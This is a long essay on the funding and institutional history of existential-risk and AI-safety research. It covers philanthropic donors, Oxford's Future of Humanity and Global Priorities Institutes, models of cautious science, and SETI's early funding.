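Cremer and Kemp also gave a partial list of the field's main donations. The largest donor listed was Open Philanthropy, the foundation created by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By December 2021 it had given more than $37 million for work on global catastrophic risks, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $196 million for work on potential risks from AI. AI received nearly 60 per cent of the total, although some of those grants had little to do with existential risk. The foundation had given the Oxford institute more than $14 million. Musk's $10 million had gone to the Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with dangerous technology, and the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin was supporting its $25 million programme on AI safety.

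Effective altruism as a whole had also become rich. The philosopher Alice Crary (2023) describes how a modestly funded Oxford venture grew until groups linked to it directed more than $400 million a year. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022) attributes part of that growth to newly rich people in Silicon Valley who wanted to give money away using the same methods they had used to make it.

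These figures show that a few people from the technology industry paid for much of the field, but not that their money changed anyone's mind. The founders can reply that their concerns came before the money. Bostrom published his first paper on existential risk in 2002. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley began in 2000 with the aim of building advanced AI sooner, and turned in 2005 to the danger that such a system might kill everyone. It then depended on gifts from a small group of private donors, according to Campos and Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Open Philanthropy did not start funding AI safety until 2015. The founders' reply is stronger for Oxford than for Cambridge, where Tallinn brought both the worry about AI and the first gift.

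Crary's *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy* (2026) disputes the usual history, in which longtermism developed late within effective altruism. She traces it to Silicon Valley, and thinks it encourages people to play down the harm that large AI companies do now. Her account of its origins has some support, because Bostrom had discussed transhumanism and AI for years on mailing lists with people from the Berkeley institute. But most of those conversations took place before the large gifts. The philosophers and the donors seem to have come from overlapping circles, and the philosopher Leif Wenar (2024) thinks they captured each other.

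If so, the donors influenced the field more by choosing whom to fund than by telling researchers what to study. They could find people who already wanted to research AI, so they did not need to ask for it. By 2021 Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 citations combined, while the Copenhagen scholars' 2018 paper on vulnerability and exposure had 24. Cremer and Kemp admit that the comparison is imperfect, and the Copenhagen paper was much newer. But a donor looking for the field's leading ideas would have found Bostrom's first, and each grant to people who shared them would have made them easier for the next donor to find.

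### Choosing whom to fund

Commenters on Cremer's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, disagreed about whether a funder can judge the quality of work whose conclusions it rejects. One said that a Christian foundation may reasonably require its grantees to accept the Bible. Another replied that research by people who all share an assumption may be worse at finding the truth, and that funders easily mistake disagreement for poor quality.

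Michael Plant, a philosopher who founded the Happier Lives Institute, described an applicant's experience of this in the same discussion. From 2015 he told the charity evaluator GiveWell about once a year that it should take more account of how happy people say they are. By his account, the staff gave vague objections that changed from one meeting to the next, and other effective altruists ignored the idea because GiveWell did. GiveWell engaged with it properly only after some of its donors asked for its opinion. An Open Philanthropy researcher replied that he had examined the subject in 2015 and found poorly tested measures and unconvincing studies. Plant's subject was not existential risk, but his case shows how little an applicant can learn from being turned down, since a funder that has read the evidence and disagrees looks much the same from outside as one that has not read it.

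Large gifts without conditions can also free researchers. A public grant usually pays for a project that the applicant has described in advance and that referees from established disciplines have approved. A director with unrestricted money can hire an unusual person and wait to see what happens. Cremer and Kemp wrote their critique while working at centres that donors had made possible. But the director has most of this freedom. A researcher whose contract ends in two years still has to please the director, who has to find the next gift.

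### Fear of losing a grant

Cremer (2021), in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, wrote that the paper was the most emotionally draining she and Kemp had written. The published text was version 28. More than twenty people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. Many were generous and improved the arguments. According to Cremer, others told the pair that the field had no dominant approach and welcomed criticism, but then tried to stop the paper from being published, largely because it might offend funders. These reviewers, often senior scholars, said in private that critics of the movement's central figures might lose access to its money, including Open Philanthropy's. Cremer did not name them, and said she did not know whether their fear was justified.

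Funders quickly replied to the post. William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, said he was sorry to hear of her experience and offered to find money for more work of the kind. A grantmaker promised that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutions. Someone from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had warned them did not speak for the foundation. These people probably meant what they said, but they were writing in public about a paper that everyone was discussing, and an unknown postdoc could not rely on the same treatment. Fear of funders can also have an effect without any threat, because senior scholars who guess that a funder will be angry may discourage a junior colleague without checking with the funder.

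Some reviewers may simply have thought the paper was weak. Cremer reported that Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had run Kemp's centre, called it polemical and advised the authors to concentrate on one part and to compare the techno-utopian approach with its alternatives. Ó hÉigeartaigh joined the discussion only to deny that he had posted criticism under another name, adding that he expected the final version to be much better than the draft he had seen. Other readers complained that the paper covered too much and ignored the case for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. They also thought it unfair to Bostrom, who had discussed worldwide surveillance as a possible response if certain technologies made the destruction of civilisation very likely. Cremer answered that Bostrom had published the idea in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and that readers in power might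 overlook that condition.

It later emerged that Torres, by then a fierce public opponent of longtermism, had worked with Kemp on an early draft. Critics said Cremer and Kemp should have disclosed this, and wondered whether hostility to Torres explained the reaction. Cremer replied that the reviewers she had complained about had not known about that draft, and that she and Kemp had since written an essentially different paper. She also said that effective altruists had been kind to her since the paper came out.

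A group of effective altruists made a similar complaint anonymously in *It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?* (2023). They expected many colleagues to agree with much of it but keep quiet, because those who spoke up could lose their careers, their place in the community and any future grant. A defender of the movement asked which major critics, apart from Cremer and Kemp, had suffered. The group replied that there were few examples because frightened people do not publish. That may be true, but it makes the claim very hard to test, since a lack of victims then counts as evidence of fear.

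Critics inside the movement's institutions did publish, and some attacked its central calculations. The philosopher David Thorstad wrote "High risk, low reward" while at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund. The paper's main argument uses a simple model in which each century of human life has value *v* and the chance of extinction is *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If *r* is one in six, Ord's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century, the future is worth five centuries of human life. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds only *f* × *v*, however large *r* is. Halving this century's risk would therefore add only half a century's worth of value, because some later danger would probably kill everyone anyway.

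The figures are astronomical again if the risk soon falls close to zero and stays there. Many longtermists expect this, but Thorstad thinks they have not given good enough reasons. Cremer and Kemp complain that the field's values are unrepresentative. Thorstad's argument is more awkward for longtermists because it accepts those values and questions the calculation. An institute employed him to make this argument, so it evidently did not require everyone it paid to agree.

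### Careers and friendships

Donors can also influence a field by paying to recruit people into it. Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang studied this at Princeton's centre for information technology policy. In 2024 they described AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. They examined four activities through which the community produces and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

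Their study opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and looks for advice on doing good. The student takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads the community's safety papers in the evenings. The student only then notices that the same community has influenced the student's big decisions and is also influencing companies, journalists and governments.

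Prizes give donors a particularly direct say in what gets studied, since whoever offers a prize chooses both the question and the winner. In 2026 Manifund, a charity that funds projects in and around effective altruism, asked for essays on how to handle the movement's coming wealth, how to build an AI safety community in San Francisco and how to make better use of forecasting. One entrant argued that forecasting was overrated and that donors should stop paying for it. In *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* (2026), the organiser disagreed with the essay but gave it an honourable mention, though he had still chosen the topics entrants wrote about.

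Ahmed and her colleagues can show that donors supported many parts of this community and that people move easily between them, but not what its members would have believed without the money. To find that out, someone would have to compare people who won fellowships with similar people who narrowly missed them, and follow both groups for years. The community also survived the loss of one of its largest funders when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, which suggests that something besides money holds it together. Economists and lawyers also recruit students, give career advice and award prizes, but in AI safety the same few patrons have unusually often paid for the advice, the fellowship and the job.

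Ahmed has since criticised the results more openly. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says work based on the prospect of artificial general intelligence, or AI that outperforms people at most tasks, gets far more money than work on the everyday harm AI already does. She also objects to philanthropists paying for journalists' fellowships in major newsrooms, because some of the journalists arrive with the community's ideas about AI. By her estimate, about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety, so a reader could easily mistake a minority opinion for the consensus.

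Friendships can have some of the same effects as grants. Campos and Schiff report that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Berkeley institute, introduced two founders of the AI company DeepMind to Peter Thiel, then the institute's main donor. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. Someone outside that circle would not have got the introduction. Campos and Schiff also mention the criticism that AI safety is close to a monoculture, which they partly blame on the norms of a single online community. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual world outside universities escaped some of academia's burdens but may have lost some of its strengths. Most new fields start with people who know each other, and Frickel and Gross would count a place to meet recruits as an advantage. These close ties become a problem when friends also review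 each other's papers and recommend each other for grants.

### The charge against the whole project

The 2024 study by Ahmed's group appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* reports that the issue's editors believe the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their own journals. The same issue included a much broader attack by Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who once helped lead Google's AI ethics team. They group transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and trace them to early twentieth-century eugenics. They think these movements and their billionaire supporters inspired both the race to build artificial general intelligence and the warnings about it. They want engineers to give up that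 goal and build systems for specific purposes, which can be properly tested.

Cremer and Kemp think the field is worth having and want to reform it. Gebru and Torres think its main concern comes from the same utopian ideas as the danger itself, so more varied funders would not fix the field. Some of the financial history supports them. Thiel funded both warnings about AI and a company that set out to build it, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI. Their argument about the origins of the concern is weaker, because somebody can worry about losing control of AI without having heard of transhumanism. A worry with disreputable origins can also be correct, and Price would call dismissing it for those origins a reputation trap.

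### Who pays in 2026

Cremer and Kemp's figures stop in 2021, and the mix of funders has changed a good deal since. Published grants for AI safety from 2005 to mid-2026 total about $764 million, excluding pledges and gifts without a breakdown. Government bodies gave roughly 40 per cent of this, nearly all since 2023. Of these, Britain's AI Security Institute gave the most, about $159 million, followed by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with about $74 million. Canada, Australia and the US National Science Foundation provided most of the remaining government money. Venture capitalists have also invested about $268 million in AI safety start-ups.

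Government funding weakens the claim that a few philanthropists control research on AI safety, but it weakens the same claim about existential risk research at universities much less. Governments pay mainly for testing and securing AI systems, not for philosophers and historians to think about extinction. Governments also have their own preferences. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its equivalent the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Researchers who want government money have good reason to describe their work as security.

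Open Philanthropy also changed in November 2025, when it became Coefficient Giving and reorganised into 13 funds that take money from several donors. It had previously relied mainly on Moskovitz and Tuna. Cremer had asked for something close to this when she called for big funding bodies to be broken up. But one of her readers had warned that a field gains little from having many funders if they all think alike.

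The next large source of money may test that warning. The seven founders of the AI company Anthropic have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. In an essay that won a Manifund prize, Sophie Kim and Ady Mehta cited an estimate that the pledges were worth about $37.8 billion at the company's valuation at the time, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had given away in its history. Spending 5 per cent of that in a year would amount to $1.9 billion, more than twice all the itemised grants for AI safety since 2005. The founders have not promised it all to AI safety, and the shares could fall. Other employees have also pledged shares, and the prize's organiser expects about a hundred Anthropic donors where the movement once had one large donor, Moskovitz, though the hundred would share an employer and many would share a social circle.

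They would also be paying for research on dangers that their own company might cause. A researcher who concluded that companies like Anthropic should stop developing more powerful AI might then have to ask the people who run one of them for the next grant.

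## The view that the university was the heaviest cost

Many who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) think the university restricted them far more than any donor did. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave the institute £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. The money was unrestricted, but much of it remained unspent. The faculty had too few administrators to process the institute's hiring, and then stopped it from hiring at all. Oxford closed the institute in 2024.

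Nearly everything known about the dispute comes from the institute's side. Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's first researchers, warns in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. The journalist Tom Ough also relied mainly on former staff for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), but he collected more of the complaints against them.

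### Three years under James Martin

Nick Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's philosophy faculty when he learned that James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology, planned to fund research on the future at the university. Bostrom made his case to the fundraising office, and staff liked to tell a story that Oxford also seated the two men together at a dinner for donors. In 2005 Martin gave the university more than £70 million, its largest gift until then, and a small part of it paid for a few researchers for three years. Martin thought humanity would either secure its future or ruin it this century, and he spoke up for the institute whenever he visited. Sandberg gives Martin much of the credit for the institute's existence, because academic funders prefer subjects that already have prestige, a track record and a home discipline.

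Even with Martin's money, the institute had to meet the faculty's standards. Outside academics sat on its appointment panels, so candidates needed work they could follow. Besides Bostrom, the institute had only three salaried researchers. They felt strong pressure to write "academically legible" papers, sometimes on less relevant subjects, to pay the bills and fit in. Their first large project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. They delivered what the contract required and tried to protect some time for the questions they cared about. Between November 2005 and July 2007 they produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books.

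Much of this pressure came from a shortage of money. Sandberg quotes a commenter who complained that the institute had to "chase academic funding pots" because private donors gave too little, and who worried that donors would then hold the scattered output against it. The grant for work on human enhancement came from the European Union, and a centre outside the university with the same small budget might well have taken similar contracts. Conditions improved as donations grew. Bostrom's staff had no duty to teach, and over time they felt less need to publish in journals.

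### Forty staff and 308 emails

After Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, money came in faster. The European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on making decisions under radical uncertainty, and Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million the year before its record grant. In 2018 the institute started a two-year programme for young researchers and scholarships for Oxford doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff. According to Ough, it had become larger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

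The faculty still handled the institute's money and contracts. One of the institute's administrators invented a joke unit called the Oxford, equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. It took that many emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. At three minutes an email, that is more than fifteen hours. Staff presumably remembered this grant because it was a bad case, and a typical one may have taken far fewer emails. But paperwork is most burdensome for small grants, which are often all a researcher needs to try out an odd idea.

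The hiring rules probably did more harm. Sandberg reports that it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. The founders had justified the institute by saying that no single discipline could handle the subject, yet every contract went through the philosophy faculty. Candidates also needed a conventional academic career, usually with a postdoctoral post at an elite university, and this sometimes stopped the institute from hiring people from under-represented groups. Its largest team, which worked on AI governance, left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions.

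Bostrom told Ough that the faculty's idea of hiring was to find somebody to teach ancient philosophy and then, forty years later, find a successor. This is a caricature, but a faculty with students to teach does have to plan that way, and it may have to keep a bad hire until the person retires. Niel Bowerman, the institute's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, described the difference more fairly. He said the faculty valued papers that appeared in prestigious journals and were cited by other scholars, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

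Bostrom's institute made no permanent appointments. It offered contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30 per cent of them. Sandberg recommends the practice to anyone starting a similar institute, because short contracts let a director who can't dismiss people still take a chance on an unusual candidate. Short contracts also made the institute very easy to shrink. If 40 people all hold such contracts and the director extends 30 per cent, nine to fourteen people leave in an average year.

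### The freeze and the closure

Late in 2020 the institute lost the power to hire. Sandberg says the faculty imposed the freeze and also stopped the institute from raising funds. Oxford had paused appointments more widely during the pandemic, which may explain how the freeze began. But the Global Priorities Institute, another young research centre in the same faculty, was apparently still recruiting long afterwards. Every former employee Ough spoke to believed the freeze was meant to stifle their work.

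The university's procedures also got in the way of urgent research. Jan Kulveit had led a project that forecast the first wave of COVID-19, and wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but accepting it through the university proved too complicated, partly because Kulveit needed to pay outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. Nobody can say how much good the forecasts would have done, but the institute clearly lost research on the kind of danger it existed to study.

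The faculty sometimes negotiated exceptions to the freeze, but contracts kept running out. By June 2022 staff numbers had fallen to their 2017 level. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left that month. The faculty sent a part-time administrator, who covered a fraction of her hours.

In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a 1996 email in which he had called black people less intelligent than white people. He had learned that Torres, the critic of longtermism, was about to release it. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. During those months he could not contact his colleagues. They wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but the university would discuss that only with Bostrom, its director. Late in 2023 the faculty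 announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, a month after one researcher learned of the closure from a university IT worker who told him to return his computer.

Senior staff had tried to save the Future of Humanity Institute. They discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty, leaving the university altogether, and appointing a chief executive while Bostrom continued to direct the research. Ough reports that they suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the move to physics, but doesn't confirm it. They could perhaps have left, as the governance team had done, but even those who thought the university was suffocating them valued their association with Oxford and were reluctant to give it up.

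### The faculty's side

Oxford has said very little about why it closed the institute. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided on the closure after doing so. The spokesperson also recognised the institute's contribution to an emerging field and said that researchers elsewhere at Oxford were likely to continue the work. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute and that the 1996 email had played no part in the decision. The student newspaper Cherwell reported in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* that he blamed administrative headwinds and a "pressure to conform". Several former staff say relations worsened after Chris Timpson became the faculty's chair in 2018. Timpson declined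 Ough's request for an interview.

The best evidence for the faculty's side comes from the institute's own people. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked there before he ran CSER, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty ended up paying the monthly charges. These were trivial matters, but the faculty had to answer for the institute's conduct and had little reason to be patient. A scholar in another department had the impression that the philosophers already had a low opinion of the institute.

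Sandberg admits that the institute's larger failure was investing too little in university politics to form a stable relationship with the faculty. He says it also badly misjudged, several times, how people elsewhere in the university would take its messages, and kept the informal habits of a small group for too long. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. His resignation letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there, and Bostrom thinks it set the institute back by about a year.

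Staff also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. According to Ough's sources, Oxford did not take this well. Open Philanthropy, which was behind the faculty's largest gift, could pay for researchers but could not get them contracts, and this counts against the view that donors controlled the field.

Bostrom had once seen an advantage in Oxford's slowness. In a 2018 poem he described a "magisterial inefficiency" with hiding places where fragile weeds could bloom, and joked that the researchers' superhero costumes blended in with the scholarly gowns. But the institute could not stay hidden once it had grown from four people to forty and won a record grant. The faculty's rules plainly did damage, but the quarrel seems to have been mostly about administration, and there is little sign that Oxford as a whole objected to the subject. Toby Ord, one of the institute's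 senior researchers, went on to study AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, which was also founded with James Martin's money.

### Why cautious research pays

The trouble at Oxford may have been a matter of personalities. Adrian Currie, a philosopher of science who worked at CSER with support from its Templeton grant, gives a more general reason to expect it. He argues in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* that science now rewards safe, productive work, while the study of existential risk needs creative work. He uses "creativity" to mean researchers' willingness to look for answers far from familiar ones.

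Currie calls a search cold when it works methodically through nearby answers, and hot when it leaps between distant ones. Most people asked to continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 say 9, but those digits also begin the decimal expansion of 359/2645, in which the next digit is 2. A cold searcher would try many rules about odd numbers before thinking of that one. Currie takes the contrast partly from psychologists' work on children, who usually solve problems less efficiently than adults but do better when the answer follows an unusual pattern. A community of cautious people can also be creative if they start from very different assumptions.

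For over a century palaeontologists conducted a cold search of this kind. They divided dinosaurs into bird-hipped and lizard-hipped groups and assigned each new fossil to one or the other. In 2017 three researchers reanalysed the evidence and proposed a different family tree. Critics defended the old tree but could not show that it fitted the evidence better. Whichever tree is right, Currie thinks the field became more creative because palaeontologists could now pursue hypotheses that the old division had excluded.

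Currie takes many of his reasons for thinking that science has become colder from another philosopher, Kyle Stanford. Professional scientists depend on their peers for jobs and, since the Second World War, for grants, which tend to go to projects whose goals the applicant can state in advance. The head of a big laboratory who pursues a strange idea risks the careers of everyone who works there. Currie adds that only three or four in every hundred British doctoral students will get a permanent university post, so few of them can safely take such risks, and that Price's reputation traps increase the danger.

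Currie thinks caution suits existential risk research badly, though it may suit most subjects. Researchers lack past cases to learn from, and they cannot isolate and test the systems involved, which affect one another. An extreme solar flare, for instance, would disable satellites, and the damage to trade, transport, health and politics would depend on how each affected the others. Researchers also do not know whether they have listed the right dangers. Currie compares them to palaeontologists, who have little evidence and make progress by telling speculative stories about the past and then looking for ways to test them.

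He calls a scientific community "well adapted" when its incentives promote the results people want from it, given how hard those results are to get. He thinks scientists adapt to incentives well enough, and that the question is whether the incentives are the right ones. He mentions some promising experiments, such as US National Science Foundation grants for exploratory research and a journal that publishes any result with sound methods. He leaves the choice of remedies to later work, but says any remedies should include safety nets for the researchers whose careers would be at stake.

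FHI was close to the kind of place that Currie's argument supports. Its staff used whiteboards to sketch ideas about interstellar war and about music in a world with more than one dimension of time, and they cared more about good ideas than about credentials. But Currie also lists centralised funding as a cause of caution, because a few funders will tend to support similar projects. By 2021 a single foundation was paying for much of existential risk research. Researchers who left the university would no longer have needed the philosophers' approval, but they would still have needed the foundation's.

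Currie's argument also assumes that more creativity, in his sense, would improve the research. Schneider (2020), in *Creativity in the social epistemology of science*, thinks nobody yet understands the connection well enough to be sure. He bases his objection on the physicist Carlo Rovelli's 2018 complaint that theoretical physicists were too fond of trying arbitrary new ideas and took too little notice of what established theories had already taught them. If Rovelli is right, a field can search very widely and still do poor research.

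Currie partly concedes the point, admitting that his definition does not clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one. The difficulty is greater for existential risk than for physics, because without experiments researchers have to rely on their colleagues' judgement, and Currie blames that reliance for making science timid.

### How caution can spread without anyone choosing it

Stanford and Currie mainly describe scientists who look at the rewards and choose to play it safe. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, asked whether caution could spread even if no scientist made that choice. Her model grew out of the workshop on risk and the culture of science that CSER held in 2017. In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, O'Connor (2019) treats laboratories as an evolving population, in which successful laboratories train students who go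 on to found similar ones.

The simulation starts with 100 laboratories, each equally likely to be cautious or risk-taking, and all of them do research in every round. A cautious laboratory succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and each success earns it one unit of credit, which stands for publications, fame and all other academic rewards. A risk-taking laboratory succeeds less often but earns more, from 2 to 20 units depending on the version of the model. For each risk-taker, the program draws a random number *x* between 0 and 1 and sets the chance of success at *cx*² − 0.02, or at zero if that is negative. If *c* is 0.2, the chances range from zero to 18 per cent and average about 5 per cent, and nearly a third of the risk-takers can never succeed.

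After each round of research, the program picks some laboratories at random, say ten, and removes the oldest, as if its head had retired. It then picks another ten, and the one with the most accumulated credit produces a new laboratory. A student from a cautious laboratory does cautious work with the same 80 per cent chance of success. A student of a risk-taker also takes risks, but inherits the supervisor's chance of success only with probability *t*; otherwise the program draws a new one. O'Connor ran each version of the model 1,000 times, for 1,000 rounds each time.

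With *c* set at 0.2 and a risky success earning 10 units, risk-takers and cautious laboratories took over about equally often in O'Connor's simulations, even when students never inherited their supervisor's chance of success. Risk-takers earned less on average, about 0.5 units a round against 0.8 for cautious laboratories. But only the most successful laboratory in each group of ten produced a successor, so the best performers mattered more than the averages. A risk-taker with an 18 per cent chance of success earned 1.8 units a round, more than twice what a cautious laboratory earned.

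Risk-taking became more common when O'Connor increased competition by making the groups larger, so that each new laboratory came from the winner among more rivals. Stanford had suggested that competition for jobs makes science more cautious. Both could be true, since competition may make most individuals cautious and still favour the few who take risks and succeed. O'Connor warns against reading too much into her result, because her model leaves out the pressure on young researchers to publish quickly.

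Caution does better when success is hard to pass on. When a risky success was worth 7 units, cautious laboratories usually took over if students seldom inherited their supervisor's chance of success, and risk-takers became more likely to take over as inheritance became more reliable. In O'Connor's examples, a student of someone who documents the ecology of salamanders can document more salamanders, but a student of Einstein can't expect to repeat Einstein's success. The student of a successful risk-taker takes a new risk with no better odds than anyone else's, so the supervisor's line tends to die out.

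O'Connor offers this as an account of how science could become conservative, without claiming that it did. The model doesn't include faculties or foundations, so it cannot explain what happened at Oxford, but it gives a reason to ask whether an unusual institute's students can go on doing the same work in universities. Many of FHI's former staff have done well in AI companies, think tanks and government agencies, which the institute counted as success. In its farewell message, which appears in BioEdge's *Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute shuts its doors*, it said that topics once "at the margins of a single philosophy department" now occupied AI companies, governments, charities and specialised research centres. But people who leave for companies and ministries do not sit on a philosophy faculty's committees and supervise few of its doctoral students.

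### An institute that fitted in better

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was better at placing its people in universities. It opened at Oxford in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. Like FHI, it wanted to do work that would not come from what it called "the normal run of academic research". But its researchers wrote mainly for the journals of established disciplines, and their papers on the long-term future, extinction and AI appeared in journals such as *Ethics* and the *American Economic Review*. Under Hilary Greaves, its first director, GPI created a community of philosophers and economists interested in the subject, according to Vivalt's *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* (2023). Its training programme for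 future economics doctoral students placed people at Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics, among other universities.

In November 2024, seven months after FHI closed, Ough pointed out that GPI had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy. He described it as less zany than FHI and "more academically legible", a quality FHI's early researchers had felt obliged to produce. The comparison suggests that FHI's way of working harmed it more than its subject did. It also counts somewhat against Currie, because GPI's researchers got unusual arguments past ordinary referees, including Thorstad's challenge to the value of preventing extinction. But GPI worked mainly in philosophy, economics and psychology, whose methods journal editors already understood. It had no biosecurity team and did not need to pay software engineers to forecast an epidemic.

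The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed too, at the end of July 2025. On its closing page, it lists its papers, workshops and former trainees and says that a community of interested researchers will continue parts of its work, but it gives no reason for the closure. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that the faculty stifled GPI as well. Still, nobody can now cite GPI as proof that an institute that behaved well and published respectable work would be safe at Oxford.

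Universities also close interdisciplinary centres that have nothing to do with existential risk. University College London announced in February 2026 that it would disband its Institute of Advanced Studies, which worked mainly in the arts and humanities, because it was no longer financially sustainable, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL axes ‘utopian’ Institute of Advanced Studies* (2026). FHI probably didn't close for lack of money, since it left much of its largest grant unspent. GPI may have closed for a financial reason like UCL's, an administrative one like FHI's, or another that neither GPI nor Oxford has made public.

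## SETI: public money lost and private donors found

The founders of the existential risk centres hoped that famous scientists would make their subject respectable. SETI's supporters had tried the same thing decades earlier, and it largely worked among scientists. In 1982 seven Nobel prize winners and the committee that sets priorities for American astronomy publicly supported the search, and NASA funded it every year from 1983. Congress still cancelled the programme in 1993, and donors have funded most of the search since.

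### From a paper in *Nature* to a NASA office

In 1959 the Cornell physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison argued in *Nature* that microwaves would be a good way to send a message between the stars. A signal on a narrow band of frequencies needs little power, and dust does not absorb it. Frank Drake had reached much the same idea independently. During his two-month search in 1960 he picked up an artificial-looking pattern that came from a secret military radar.

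A year later the National Academy of Sciences sponsored a small meeting at Green Bank, and Drake wrote an equation to organise the discussion. It estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors: the rate at which suitable stars form, the share of them with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the shares of those planets on which life, intelligence and detectable technology appear, and the length of time a civilisation stays detectable. Drake estimated about 10,000. Estimates at the meeting ranged from fewer than a thousand to a billion, because scientists had hard data on only one of the factors.

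NASA became involved in SETI through John Billingham, a physician who had designed a cooling garment for the Apollo spacesuits. His own account is in NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015), along with Stephen Garber's political history of the programme. In 1971 Billingham helped organise Project Cyclops, a summer study of how to build a telescope for the search. The full design had 1,000 dishes, each 100 metres across, and would have cost $6 billion to $10 billion. Engineers could have built it in stages and started searching with a single dish. But Billingham had asked for an artist's picture of the whole array, and many people who saw it concluded that SETI needed all the money at once.

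NASA provided its first $140,000 in 1974. Billingham knew that most scientists still didn't consider the subject respectable, so he recruited eminent people to a series of workshops that Morrison chaired. The participants included Carl Sagan, the physicist Charles Townes and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. People had been calling the subject CETI, for communication with extraterrestrial intelligence, but at a meeting in December 1975 the participants replaced "communication" with "search" because they planned only to listen.

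Astronomers had meanwhile written encouragingly about SETI in their survey of priorities for the 1970s, and they recommended it more firmly in the surveys for the next two decades. These endorsements were not wholly independent, because Drake played a major part in writing the relevant section of the first survey and sat on the committee for the third.

### Proxmire's two attacks

In February 1978 Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin gave NASA's SETI plans his Golden Fleece award, a monthly prize for wasteful public spending. According to CAFE's *We Have Looked in the Haystack Very Little*, he accused the agency of trying to profit from public enthusiasm for *Star Wars* and *Close Encounters of the Third Kind*. Congress then refused NASA's request for $2 million.

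Many SETI supporters blamed Proxmire, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that handled NASA's budget. Marcia Smith, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service who had been a consultant to Morrison's workshops, disagreed in *Confronting Political Realities* (Smith, 1980). She pointed out that Congress kept funding the space shuttle although Proxmire opposed it, and had paid to extend NASA's Moon rock laboratory even after he gave that a Golden Fleece too. She thought NASA had made a mistake by giving SETI its own budget line before it had enough support. Some radio astronomers feared that SETI would take money from their own projects. The National Academy of Sciences had produced no study in SETI's favour because NASA had not requested one for so small a sum.

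Smith is persuasive about the lack of support but less so about the budget line. Only $600,000 of the request had its own line. The other $1.4 million was in the budget for tracking spacecraft, without a SETI label, and the House committee found and cut that part. Its staff could not find the $600,000 in NASA's three-volume request.

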